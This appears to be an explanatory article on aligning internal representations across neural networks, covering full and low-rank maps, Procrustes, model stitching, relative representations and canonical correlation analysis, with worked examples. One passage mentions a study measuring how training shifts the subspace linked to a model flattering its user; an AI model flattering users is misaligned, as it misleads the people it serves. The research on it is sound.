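# Aligning representations across neural networks: small subspaces or whole activation spaces

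## What does it mean to align two networks' representations?

Aligning two neural networks' representations means finding a rule that converts the internal states of one into good estimates of the other's. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of intermediate calculations, each of which produces a list of numbers. These lists are the network's internal states, and two networks that give the same answers generally produce different lists. Researchers want such rules partly to learn whether separately trained networks develop the same internal organisation, and partly because a tool built for one model, such as a detector for a particular concept, might then work on another without being rebuilt.

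It is an open question how much of each network the rule has to cover. A large language model's state at one point in its computation consists of thousands of numbers. Matching a few well-chosen combinations of them may be enough, or the rule may have to translate the whole state. The answer depends largely on what counts as success.

### Layers, activation vectors and paired data

In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) treat a network as a series of functions, called layers. A layer's representation of an input, or activation vector, is the list of numbers the layer computes for that input, with one entry for each unit (or neuron). The layer's activation space is the space of all possible activation vectors, and it has one dimension per unit. If a layer has 4,096 units, each input corresponds to one point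 in a 4,096-dimensional space.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, comparisons often focus on the residual stream, a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, its initial list of numbers. Every layer reads the vector through one matrix of weights and adds its output through another, so at any depth the vector is just the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added.

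*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) compares two networks by running both on the same n inputs, recording the activation vectors at a chosen layer of each, and stacking them as rows. Network A then gives a matrix X with n rows and p₁ columns, one for each unit, and network B gives a matrix Y with n rows and p₂ columns. Subtracting the mean of each column removes any constant offset. Row 12 of X and row 12 of Y belong to the same input, which makes the comparison possible. The columns are not paired in this way, because nothing connects the twelfth unit of A with the twelfth unit of B, and the two layers may have different numbers of units. An alignment map takes rows of X to estimates of the corresponding rows of Y. In the usual linear case it is a matrix M, chosen so that XM comes close to Y.

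### Why separately trained networks use different coordinates

Two networks can compute the same function with different internal coordinates. Suppose a layer multiplies a state x, written as a row of numbers, by a weight matrix W. If we replace x with xA and W with A⁻¹W, where A is any invertible matrix, the product is unchanged, because xAA⁻¹W = xW. The two versions of the network give the same output for every input, but their activation vectors may be very different.

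In a transformer the freedom is narrower, but it extends through the whole model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* while developing a method for shrinking language models. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix (QQᵀ = I), which rotates or reflects the space and preserves all lengths and angles. A transformer block reads the residual stream x with weights W_in, applies a nonlinear operation σ and writes with weights W_out, adding σ(xW_in)W_out to x. If the stream becomes xQ, and the reading and writing weights become QᵀW_in and W_outQ, the block receives xQQᵀW_in = xW_in. So σ acts on the same numbers as before, and the block's output is multiplied by Q, like the stream it is added to. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, Q need not commute with σ, because it cancels before σ applies.

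Normalisation steps between blocks could in principle invalidate the argument. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the stream by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which a rotation does change, but Ashkboos and colleagues show how to absorb that step into the neighbouring weights. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, states the one remaining condition, that the same rotation must apply to the embeddings, every layer and the output head, since they all share one stream.

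Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the task favours one rotation of the activation space over another. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measured the resulting mismatch in nine independently trained copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild activation vectors from a dictionary of directions, on one copy and applied it to the others. From the middle layers onwards, it rebuilt their activations less accurately than predicting the mean would have. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of models, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance.

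McCann also describes the fitted rotations as indistinguishable from uniformly random ones. That claim is less secure than the failure of raw transfer. Before any rotation, dictionary directions learned on different copies matched with an average best cosine above 0.9 at the intermediate layers. Among a few thousand random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.2, so this result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the rotations look random.

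Vision researchers had met the same problem earlier. For *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers from different random starts, with accuracies between 58.6 and 58.9%, and paired their units by correlation. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3. Some groups of units seemed to span the same subspace in two networks without matching unit by unit. For instance, one network might use six units for faces where another uses five. Matching individual units may have partly worked because these networks apply their nonlinear function to each unit separately, which rules out free rotation and leaves mainly the freedom to reorder units. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, found no meaningful structure when they compared ten image classifiers in their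 native coordinates, though orthogonal maps brought the last hidden layers into close agreement.

### Directions, subspaces and the spread of variance

If single coordinates mean little, it is natural to compare directions instead. A direction is a weighted combination of units, and a state's value along it is the sum of the units' activations with those weights. A subspace consists of all weighted combinations of a few directions, and its rank is the number of independent directions among them. Projecting a state onto a subspace keeps the part inside the subspace and discards the rest. If the columns of a matrix U are k perpendicular unit vectors, the projection of x onto the subspace they span is xUUᵀ.

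Rank counts a direction in which the states barely vary the same as one in which they vary enormously. The variance spectrum distinguishes the two by listing the variance along each principal component. The first component is the direction in which the states vary most, the second is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the first, and so on. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, condensed such a list into a single number. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), the exponential of the entropy of the shares pₖ. These shares are the singular values of the centred data matrix, which are proportional to the standard deviations along the principal components, each divided by their sum. The effective rank equals 1 when the states vary along only one direction, and equals the ordinary rank when they vary equally along every direction in which they vary at all. Two highly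 correlated quantities have a rank of 2 and an effective rank slightly above 1.

By this measure the residual stream is not low-dimensional. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that its effective rank is about 90% of the available dimensions in several families of language models, compared with about 60% for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens. They also deleted a component's activations and restored them one principal direction at a time. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, recovering 99% of the lost prediction quality took 39.1% of the directions for attention outputs and 96.9% for the residual stream.

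Those figures do not settle how many directions matter. Effective rank is based on standard deviations rather than variances, so it gives weak directions more weight than a variance-based count would. The count also depends on the inputs. Wang and colleagues used ten million activation vectors from general text. Guda, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, set aside the direction of each predicted token and found that the dominant variation filled only about four dimensions across 224 short, tightly controlled questions, and about fourteen across 96 varied story prompts. The answer also depends on how importance is judged. Ashkboos and colleagues deleted the weakest principal components of Llama-2 70B, removing up to a quarter of its parameters, and the model kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

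Low dimensionality is also different from sparsity. A low-dimensional representation uses few directions, while a sparse one uses few units. A single direction in a 4,096-dimensional space can be spread evenly over all the units, with 1/64 of its length on each, so a rank-one representation can involve every unit. Sparsity and rank are also separate properties of maps. A matrix that only reorders units has full rank, even though it has one non-zero entry per row, which is as sparse as an invertible matrix can be. A rank-one matrix can have no zero entries at all.

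In work on features, the properties of an input that a network represents as directions, sparsity can also mean that each input involves only a few features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature occurred only rarely, they stored more than two in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Across many inputs, these features fill the whole space, even though each input involves few of them. Evidence that a model's states are sparse combinations of features is therefore not evidence that the states lie in a small subspace.

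### Full maps and subspace maps

In the first proposal, M can be any matrix with p₁ rows and p₂ columns. A full map of this kind between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has about 16.8 million degrees of freedom. The alternative is to choose k directions in each network and match only those, using a low-rank map M = U_A C U_Bᵀ. U_A extracts k values from network A, a small k-by-k matrix C converts them, and U_B writes them into B's space. For k = 10, this map has about 82,000 degrees of freedom. It discards whatever A holds outside the chosen subspace, so the rest of B's state must come from its average or from B's own computation on the input.

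Aligning a small subspace and aligning the whole activation space are two ends of a continuum. In the method of Lu and colleagues, the number of shared dimensions is adjustable, and when it equals the number of units, the map becomes a rotation of the entire space. Researchers also choose which kinds of map to allow. A difference in scale between two networks counts as a real difference if only rotations are allowed, but as a matter of coordinates if any invertible map is. Kornblith and colleagues prefer the stricter view, arguing that networks trained from different initializations develop similar large principal components. An unrestricted linear map can stretch a low-variance direction in one network until it matches a high-variance direction in the other.

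### What makes a subspace privileged

To map between subspaces, we need a reason for choosing their directions. Calling a subspace "privileged" can mean any of three things. It may hold most of the variance, which we can compute from a single network. It may be the part that two networks share most, which we need paired data to find (canonical correlation analysis is the classic method). Or it may be the part that later layers depend on most, which we need the weights or an intervention to establish.

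These need not pick out the same directions. As the short online explainer *Subspace Geometry* puts it, principal component analysis finds a subspace and not a mechanism. Guda compared the main axes of variance in the residual stream with the direction that the output layer associates with the model's predicted next token, and found an angle of about 84 to 87 degrees between them. This is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are typically within a degree or so of perpendicular. When Guda scrambled the main axes throughout the generation of a reply, the text diverged from the original at token 1.17 on average, compared with token 22.86 for a random subspace. High-variance directions can therefore strongly affect a model's output even when they are nearly perpendicular to the output direction.

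In *Toy Models of Superposition*, a basis is privileged if the architecture makes individual coordinates special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each unit. By the rotation argument, the residual stream should have no such basis, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that trained models have one anyway. In a model with 200 million parameters, a typical layer had extreme values in 20 to 60 of its 1,280 coordinates. Applying a random rotation to an entire trained model barely changed its loss, so the model did not need those coordinates to work. They tentatively attribute the privileged basis to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time.

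A privileged subspace is still privileged after such a rotation, because it turns with the rest of the space and keeps its variance, its relation to the other network and its effect on the output. A network can have a privileged subspace or a privileged basis, either one without the other.

### Four tests of success

The most common measure of an alignment map is the share of variance it explains, R² = 1 − ‖Y − XM‖² / ‖Y‖², where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. A perfect map gets 1, and a map that does no better than guessing the mean gets 0. The score should be computed on inputs that weren't used to fit the map, because when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, an unrestricted linear map can usually fit the training data exactly, even if the two networks have nothing in common.

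Retrieval is a less strict test. It maps a state from A into B's space and finds the nearest of B's n recorded states. The test succeeds if that state belongs to the same input, which would happen by chance once in n tries on average. The mapped states can all be somewhat wrong, as long as each is closer to its partner than to any other recorded state.

Probe transfer tests whether a map from A to B preserves a particular concept, such as a positive tone in a review. A probe is a direction used to classify states by whether the concept is present. One fits the probe on B's states and applies it to states mapped from A. If it classifies them about as well as it classifies B's own states, the map has preserved that concept, even if it lost other information.

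Unlike these scores, a causal test involves running B on the mapped state. Researchers insert the mapped state into B partway through a computation (activation patching), or add a mapped steering vector, and measure how B's behavior changes. The results do not always match the other scores because, as Klabunde and colleagues note, similar outputs can come from dissimilar representations, and representations that seem similar can yield different outputs.

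### A worked example

Two units per network are enough to show how much the tests' results can differ. Let s, a and b be independent quantities that vary from input to input, with variances 1, 9 and 9. Network A's state is (s, a). Network B's state is (s, b) rotated by 45 degrees, so its two units carry (s − b)/√2 and (s + b)/√2. Suppose B's output depends only on s.

Comparing units one at a time reveals little similarity. The quantity s correlates at only 0.32 in absolute value with either unit of B, and a correlates with neither. The best full linear map from A to B gives no weight to a, because a is independent of everything in B. The map uses s to predict s/√2 for each of B's units and leaves b entirely unpredicted. B's total variance is 1 + 9 = 10 and the remaining error is 9, so R² = 1 − 9/10 = 0.10. The rotation does not affect this figure, because it preserves squared lengths.

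Adding the two mapped values and dividing by √2 recovers s exactly, even though R² is only 10%. A probe for s transfers without loss, and inserting the mapped state into B leaves B's output unchanged. Retrieval matches every mapped state correctly if distance is measured only along the direction of s. Over the whole state, the missing b outweighs the match in s, and with many inputs the nearest neighbour is usually the wrong one.

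The best full map here has rank one, so it uses only one of the two directions available to it. Variance would have been a bad guide to that direction, because the leading principal components, a in A and b in B, are unrelated, even though each holds 90% of its network's variance.

Perfect transfer depends on the assumption about B's output. If the output followed s + b instead, the mapped state would account for only a tenth of the output's variance. A high R² doesn't guarantee that behaviour transfers either. If the two networks shared the quantity with variance 9 and each held an independent quantity with variance 1, the best map would have an R² of 0.90, but it would explain none of the variance in an output that depended only on B's independent quantity.

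## How is a map between whole activation spaces fitted?

Researchers usually fit a full map by minimizing the total squared error on paired activation vectors. Their methods differ mainly in which maps they allow. A narrower set of maps usually gives a worse fit, but a good fit is then stronger evidence that the two spaces are alike.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares allows any matrix M. It can also include an offset, but this is unnecessary if both sets of states are centred. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) gives the solution as M = X⁺Y, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. If the columns of X are linearly independent, this equals (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY. The two networks can have different widths.

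Each column of M contains the coefficients of a separate regression that predicts one unit of B from all the units of A. The map therefore predicts every direction in B as well as a linear function can, even though the high-variance directions dominate R². Rescaling A's units, or applying any other invertible linear transformation to them, does not change the predictions because the refitted M undoes the change.

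A least-squares map can stretch and flatten the space, changing angles and distances. Applying a linear probe w to the mapped states XM gives XMw, which is the same as applying the probe Mw to A's original states X. So if a linear probe works after the map, the concept was already linearly readable in A.

A regression with thousands of coefficients for each unit needs many inputs. Ridge regression reduces overfitting by adding a penalty λ‖M‖² to the squared error, which makes the solution M = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY. Along each principal component of A, the penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficients by d²/(d² + λ), where d² is the sum of the squared values along that component. If λ equals the number of inputs, the coefficients shrink to 90% of their least-squares values along a component with variance 9, to 50% along one with variance 1, and to about 9% along one with variance 0.1. Ridge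 regression in effect selects a high-variance subspace without a sharp cutoff, and it can suppress a low-variance direction that B's output depends on. Its predictions also depend on the scale of A's units, unlike those of plain least squares.

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, showed that plain least squares can overfit badly. They predicted how a set of hand-designed image features changes when the image is rotated or resized, fitting about a million coefficients to 1,000 images. Ridge regression did much better than least squares, and a map with only five non-zero coefficients per output did better still. Sparsity suited that problem because rotating an image mostly moves its features to new positions. This reason doesn't apply to a map between two networks with freely rotated coordinates. When Csiszárik and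 colleagues made least-squares maps between image classifiers sparse, accuracy dropped sharply once 80 to 90% of the entries were zero.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

Procrustes alignment allows only a rotation or reflection R. Because R preserves lengths, the squared error expands to

‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

and only the last term depends on R. The matrix XᵀY is the cross-covariance of the two networks, up to a factor of n. If its singular value decomposition is UΣVᵀ, the trace equals tr(ΣVᵀRᵀU). The product VᵀRᵀU is itself orthogonal, so no entry on its diagonal can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when the product is the identity. The best rotation is therefore R = UVᵀ.

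The decomposition pairs directions in A with directions in B, starting with the pair that covaries most, and R rotates each direction in A onto its partner in B. R preserves all distances and angles between A's states, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbours. But when a pair's singular value is near zero, the pairing is close to arbitrary, so the data determine the rotation only on the subspace where the two networks covary.

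The earlier two-unit example shows how much this can worsen the fit. The networks shared only s, with variance 1, and each also held an unrelated quantity, a or b, with variance 9. The best rotation lines up s perfectly, so a probe for s transfers without loss, but the rotation also has to put a where b should be. The error is 9 + 9 = 18 against a total variance of 10, so R² = 1 − 18/10 = −0.8, which is worse than guessing the mean.

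A rotation cannot change the number of units or the overall scale. If the widths differ, one can add columns of zeros to the narrower matrix or first reduce the wider one to its main principal components. If the scales differ, one can fit a single multiplier or normalise beforehand. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, centres the columns and gives both matrices the same overall size for the standard Procrustes measure. A second version skips the rescaling, so it also measures differences in size. For linear regression, *ReSi* only centres the columns.

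### Nonlinear maps

A nonlinear map, typically a small neural network, can fit relationships that no matrix can, but a good fit is weaker evidence of shared structure. As Lenc and Vedaldi point out, if A's states determine the input, an exact map always exists, because one can recover the input from A's state and then run B on it. A flexible enough function could approximate this map for almost any two networks. A good fit would show that A's states contain the information B's states depend on, but the two networks might still organise it quite differently. Probe transfer also becomes harder to interpret, because the map itself may have computed the concept.

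The extra flexibility of a nonlinear map does not always help on new inputs. In *On the Direct Alignment of Latent Spaces*, Lähner and Moeller joined the first half of one autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to the second half of another. With 100-dimensional compressed states and 200 paired images of digits, the reconstruction error was 0.480 for a linear map and 0.625 to 0.649 for three-layer networks, compared with 0.473 for an intact autoencoder. Using the whole training set nearly closed the gap between the linear and nonlinear maps, so the nonlinear maps had mostly lacked data. With only two dimensions and the full training set, the largest nonlinear map had a lower error than the linear one, 0.704 against 0.795.

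### Model stitching

Model stitching trains the map so that B performs its task well, whether or not the mapped states resemble B's own. An input passes through A's early layers, the stitch (usually a linear map with an offset) converts the resulting state, and B's later layers produce the output. Both networks stay frozen while gradient descent trains the stitch to make this output match the correct labels or B's usual outputs.

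Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique with AlexNet, an image classifier that was wrong on 43% of test images. When they fed another network's states into its later layers without a map, the error exceeded 99%. With a stitch, the first layer of another classifier trained on the same images could replace AlexNet's without raising the error. Replacing four layers raised the error to 46%, and replacing five raised it to 50%. When the five layers came from a network trained to recognise scenes, the error was 65%, which fits the idea that early layers are generic and later ones more specific to a task.

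Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure of similarity, the stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus B's own. The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer between image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. It was at most about 5 between classifiers trained with labels and ones that learned their features without labels. An untrained source network gave a high penalty, particularly at later layers, so the stitch was not simply learning the task by itself. The penalty can also be negative, as when early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

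Csiszárik and colleagues compared stitches with least-squares maps. In ResNet-20, an image classifier, stitches recovered nearly all of B's accuracy at most layers, while least-squares maps severely reduced it at several. In a smaller classifier, they started training the stitch from the least-squares map and found that R² fell as performance improved. A small error along a direction that B's later layers amplify can do more damage than a large error elsewhere, but squared error doesn't account for this amplification.

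Bansal and colleagues consider this selectivity an advantage. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to A's states would lower a similarity score computed over all coordinates, but a stitch could ignore the noise. A stitch is a full-size matrix, but it only needs to be accurate in the subspace B's task depends on. Csiszárik and colleagues also limited task-trained and least-squares maps to rank 4, 8 or 16, and the task-trained maps gave higher accuracy at the same rank.

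### What a working stitch shows

This selectivity is also a weakness, because B's later layers may give the right answer for states that B itself never produces, and the task loss does not penalise such states. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small image classifiers, even a stitch from a late layer of A to a much earlier layer of B could reach high accuracy. They suspected that stitches were producing substitutes for the states B's layers normally receive.

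Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this by stitching networks to themselves. A sensible similarity measure should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Stitched accuracy did so for only 64% of layers in one kind of image classifier and 24% in another, while least-squares maps always did. The stitches started from those same least-squares maps, so training made them worse by this test. Some of the failures may be near-ties, since many pairs of layers reached almost full accuracy. But detectors trained on B's real states could usually distinguish the stitched states from these, often perfectly, which supports the suspicion of Hernandez and colleagues.

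Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, joined networks trained on entirely different tasks. One receiving network recognised grey handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, and the source network recognised plain patches of colour. Smith and colleagues trained a stitch on colour patches, with each colour standing for one of the ten labels. The combined network was 100% accurate at every layer they tried, although its inputs contained no digits. They then replaced the source's states with clusters of random noise and stitched these into a photograph classifier. Accuracy was 100% at the later layers, compared with the classifier's usual 76% on photographs, but below 5% at the two earliest points.

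They attribute these results to clustering, and simple algebra supports this explanation. Suppose a layer of A sorts its inputs into k tight clusters whose centres are linearly independent. A linear map can then send those centres to any k points in B's space, including points that B assigns to the correct classes. A layer with hundreds of units easily meets this condition for a ten-class task. Stitched accuracy on such a task therefore tests only about ten directions, even though the map covers the whole space. Predicting the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands should be a more demanding test, because the map must send many more states to suitable points.

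A stitch can also use information that is present in A's states but that A never learned to use. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) showed this in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* by adding coloured pixels that indicated each image's class. Neither network had been trained on such pixels, yet the stitched network came to rely on them. This happened even when the stitch was trained to match B's activations, so least squares does not avoid the problem.

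They respond to Smith and colleagues by changing the training inputs. Starting from random noise, they adjust an image until A's state at the stitched layer is almost the same as for a real photograph. They train the stitch to reproduce B's own response to the adjusted image, then test it on real photographs. If B is insensitive to the same differences as A, its response to the adjusted image is close to its response to the photograph, and the stitch learns the right map. If B is sensitive to something that A is not, the stitch learns from misleading targets and fails the test.

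Ordinary stitching had found a normal classifier and one trained to use the coloured pixels highly similar at deep layers, but with the new procedure their similarity quickly fell to chance level. A successful stitch is therefore more informative under the new procedure, at least for the image classifiers that Athanasiadis and colleagues studied. Applying the method to language models would take more work, because words can't be adjusted continuously as pixels can.

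Researchers also disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Balogh and Jelasity accept it as evidence that the two networks are functionally different, while Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good map. Starting training from the least-squares solution makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Anchors and unpaired data

Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to compare spaces without fitting a map in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2023). One chooses k anchor inputs, runs both networks on them, and describes every other state by its similarity to the anchors' states in the same network:

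r(x) = (sim(x, a₁), …, sim(x, aₖ)).

Rotating the whole space leaves r(x) unchanged whether sim is the cosine of the angle between two states or the Euclidean distance between them. Rescaling the space also leaves r(x) unchanged if sim is the cosine, as does shifting it if sim is Euclidean distance. An arbitrary linear map changes r(x) under either measure, so the method works best when the two spaces differ by little more than a rotation.

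With relative representations, researchers don't have to fit a map, but they do have to train the receiving layers to read the new coordinates. In the experiment with 100 dimensions and 200 paired images, Lähner and Moeller measured an error of 0.498 with a retrained second half and 0.491 with a fully retrained autoencoder, both slightly worse than the linear map's 0.480. With cosine similarity, r(x) contains nothing about the part of x that is perpendicular to every anchor state, so if there are fewer anchors than units, choosing the anchors means choosing a subspace.

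Anchors are still paired inputs, but vec2vec, which Jha and colleagues introduced in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), needs no pairs. It learns to translate text embeddings, vectors that each summarise a whole passage, from separate, unpaired collections of each model's vectors. Small neural networks map each model's vectors into a shared space and out again. Another network is trained to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while the translators are trained to make their output indistinguishable to it. A map could achieve this by matching the two collections as a whole while sending most passages to the wrong place. Training therefore also requires that a vector return to its starting point after a round trip, and that translation preserve the similarities between vectors.

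Jha and colleagues found that translated vectors lay close to the target model's own embeddings of the same texts, even between different architectures. The usual doubt about nonlinear maps applies less here because the translators were trained without pairs, so they could get individual passages right only if the two collections of embeddings had similar shapes. But embedding models learn to place similar texts near each other, so this result may not extend to the hidden states of other networks.

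### Which layers and tokens to pair

Methods that use paired inputs also need a rule for pairing the states within each input. For image networks, researchers usually apply the same map at every position in the image, and each position contributes a row to X and Y. For language models they can apply the same map to every token, but two models may split a text differently. One tokenizer might divide "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness", and another into "unhapp" and "iness". A common solution is to pair only tokens that end at the same character offset in the original text. In most current language models a state depends only on the text up to that point, so both states in such a pair reflect the same text, although the next token each model must predict may still differ.

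The layers of the two networks must also be paired. The simplest rule is to match them by relative depth, so if A has 16 layers and B has 32, layer 10 of A is paired with layer 20 of B. Layers can also be paired by counting back from the output. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) instead learn the pairing from data. For each layer of B, their method, MATCHA, takes a weighted average of the states from all of A's layers, with weights that vary by input. It then applies a linear map and a small nonlinear network, which are the same for all layers.

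Sudakov and colleagues fitted maps for 42 ordered pairs of language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used only the last token of each prompt to avoid having to match tokens. The table gives the share of held-out cases in which the true state of B was the nearest neighbour of the mapped state.

| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, relative depth | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
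| MATCHA's feature map, relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA, learned layer weights | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

The second and third rows differ only in how they pair layers, so the 0.09 to 0.12 improvement in retrieving the right state comes from the learned weights. The weights did much less to preserve the model's predictions, raising a measure based on the overlap between the five most likely next tokens by only 0.008 to 0.014.

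The first row may understate what linear maps can do. The dataset gives at most 1,030 training pairs per layer, which is fewer than the number of units in these models, so a linear regression without a ridge penalty is likely to overfit.

The learned weights roughly followed relative depth, but for each layer of B they were spread over several neighbouring layers of A. Keeping only the layer with the largest weight made retrieval considerably worse. States at neighbouring depths of the residual stream share most of their content, so averaging several of them could predict B's state better even if a single depth matched best. The result therefore does not show that a layer in one model has several true counterparts in the other.

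## How do canonical correlation and related methods find a shared subspace?

The R² of a full map measures how well A's state predicts B's, but it doesn't identify the directions the two networks share. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from 1936, finds those directions. It picks one direction in each activation space so that the states' values along the two directions are as correlated as possible. It then picks a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until one of the spaces has no directions left.

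### Whitening and decomposition

As before, X and Y hold the centred states of networks A and B, with one row per input. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, derive the solution by first whitening each space. Whitening rotates the states onto their principal components, divides each component by its size and rotates back:

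X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Ỹ = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2).

Whitened states vary equally in every direction. For unit vectors p and q, the correlation between X̃p and Ỹq is therefore simply pᵀX̃ᵀỸq.

The next step is the singular value decomposition X̃ᵀỸ = UPVᵀ. The maximum of pᵀX̃ᵀỸq is the largest singular value, reached when p and q are the first columns of U and V. The diagonal entries of P, ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, are the canonical correlations. They lie between 0 and 1, and there are as many as the narrower layer has units.

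Undoing the whitening gives the canonical directions in the original units, (XᵀX)^(−1/2)uᵢ for A and (YᵀY)^(−1/2)vᵢ for B. The states' values along these directions are called canonical variables. Each canonical variable is uncorrelated with all the others in either network, except its partner in the other network.

Procrustes alignment decomposes XᵀY in the same way but without whitening, so it pairs directions by covariance, which favours those with high variance. CCA pairs them by correlation alone.

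The canonical pairs also give an alignment map. The least-squares map from A to B equals

M = (XᵀX)^(−1/2) U P Vᵀ (YᵀY)^(1/2),

so keeping only the first k pairs gives a map of rank k. This map reads k canonical variables from A, shrinks each by its correlation and writes the results into B's space.

### What invariance gains and loses

Multiplying A's states by any invertible matrix T leaves the canonical variables and correlations unchanged, because every weighted combination of the old units is also a weighted combination of the new ones. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) brought CCA to the comparison of deep networks in *SVCCA*, and valued it for this invariance. CCA can compare two networks with unrelated coordinates, or even different widths, without matching their units.

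CCA ignores how much the states vary along each direction. As Kornblith and colleagues point out, it gives a pair of networks that match only in their large principal components the same score as a pair that match only in their small ones. They argue that scale is informative partly because training depends on it. In a linear network, for example, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Because rotations are the only changes of basis that a transformer's residual stream allows, CCA also ignores some differences that would change the model's output.

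Whitening also amplifies noise. If the states vary a thousand times less along one direction than along another, whitening scales both to the same variance, which magnifies any numerical error along the low-variance direction.

### Principal angles

Over n inputs, each unit's activations form a vector with n entries, and the vectors from all of a layer's units span a subspace of n-dimensional space. Pezeshki, Scharf and colleagues (2004), in *Empirical canonical correlation analysis in subspaces*, show that the canonical correlations CCA measures on a sample are the cosines of the principal angles between two such subspaces. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. An angle of zero means that both layers contain the same quantity, up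 to scale.

Principal angles can also compare two subspaces of a single activation space, where each vector has one entry per unit. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to measure how further training moves the subspace associated with a behaviour, such as flattering the user. If the columns of U₁ and U₂ are orthonormal bases of two k-dimensional subspaces, the overlap ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²/k is the average squared cosine of the principal angles, which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/D, or about 0.002 for k = 10 and D = 4,096.

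This comparison requires common coordinates, which separately trained models lack, although two versions of one model usually share them. To compare 23 models from four families, the same researchers reduced each model's states to a few coordinates, then aligned these using canonical correlation analysis (CCA) on matched examples.

### Restoring the role of variance

Researchers usually turn the list of canonical correlations into one score by taking their mean or the mean of their squares, as Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey. Both averages give every pair of canonical directions the same weight. Raghu and colleagues' singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first removes low-variance directions by keeping only enough principal components of each layer to explain 99% of the variance. It then runs CCA on those components and averages the correlations.

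They illustrate the need for this step with three layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. The other 150 dimensions are noise in B but useful information in C. CCA gives the same 50 perfect correlations for A and B as for A and C, although A captures all the useful information in B and only part of it in C. Discarding low-variance directions distinguishes the two cases if the noise has low variance and the useful information does not.

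Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found were important for classification. They trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and applied SVCCA to a layer with 512 units. Projecting the layer onto its top 25 SVCCA directions, with no retraining, gave nearly the same accuracy as using the whole layer. Subspaces made of random units or of the most active units needed far more dimensions to match that accuracy. This is good evidence that a small subspace can be enough for a ten-way classification, but weaker evidence that directions are useful because they are shared. The comparison did not include the top 25 principal components, which might have worked equally well.

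Morcos and colleagues keep every direction but weight the correlations. In projection-weighted CCA, the weight of pair i is Σⱼ|⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|, where hᵢ is the pair's canonical variable in one of the networks, scaled to unit length, and zⱼ is the activation vector of unit j in that network. Dividing by the total makes the weights sum to 1. A canonical variable that accounts for much of the layer's activity therefore gets more weight.

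Morcos and colleagues based this on how layers change during training. When they compared a layer at different times with its final state, many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that settled earliest remained stable, while the 100 least settled soon lost their correlation with the layer's later states. They interpret the unstable directions as noise. In a synthetic test with known shared and unshared parts, the plain mean understated the shared part more as they added noise dimensions. SVCCA did better, and the weighted mean was the most robust.

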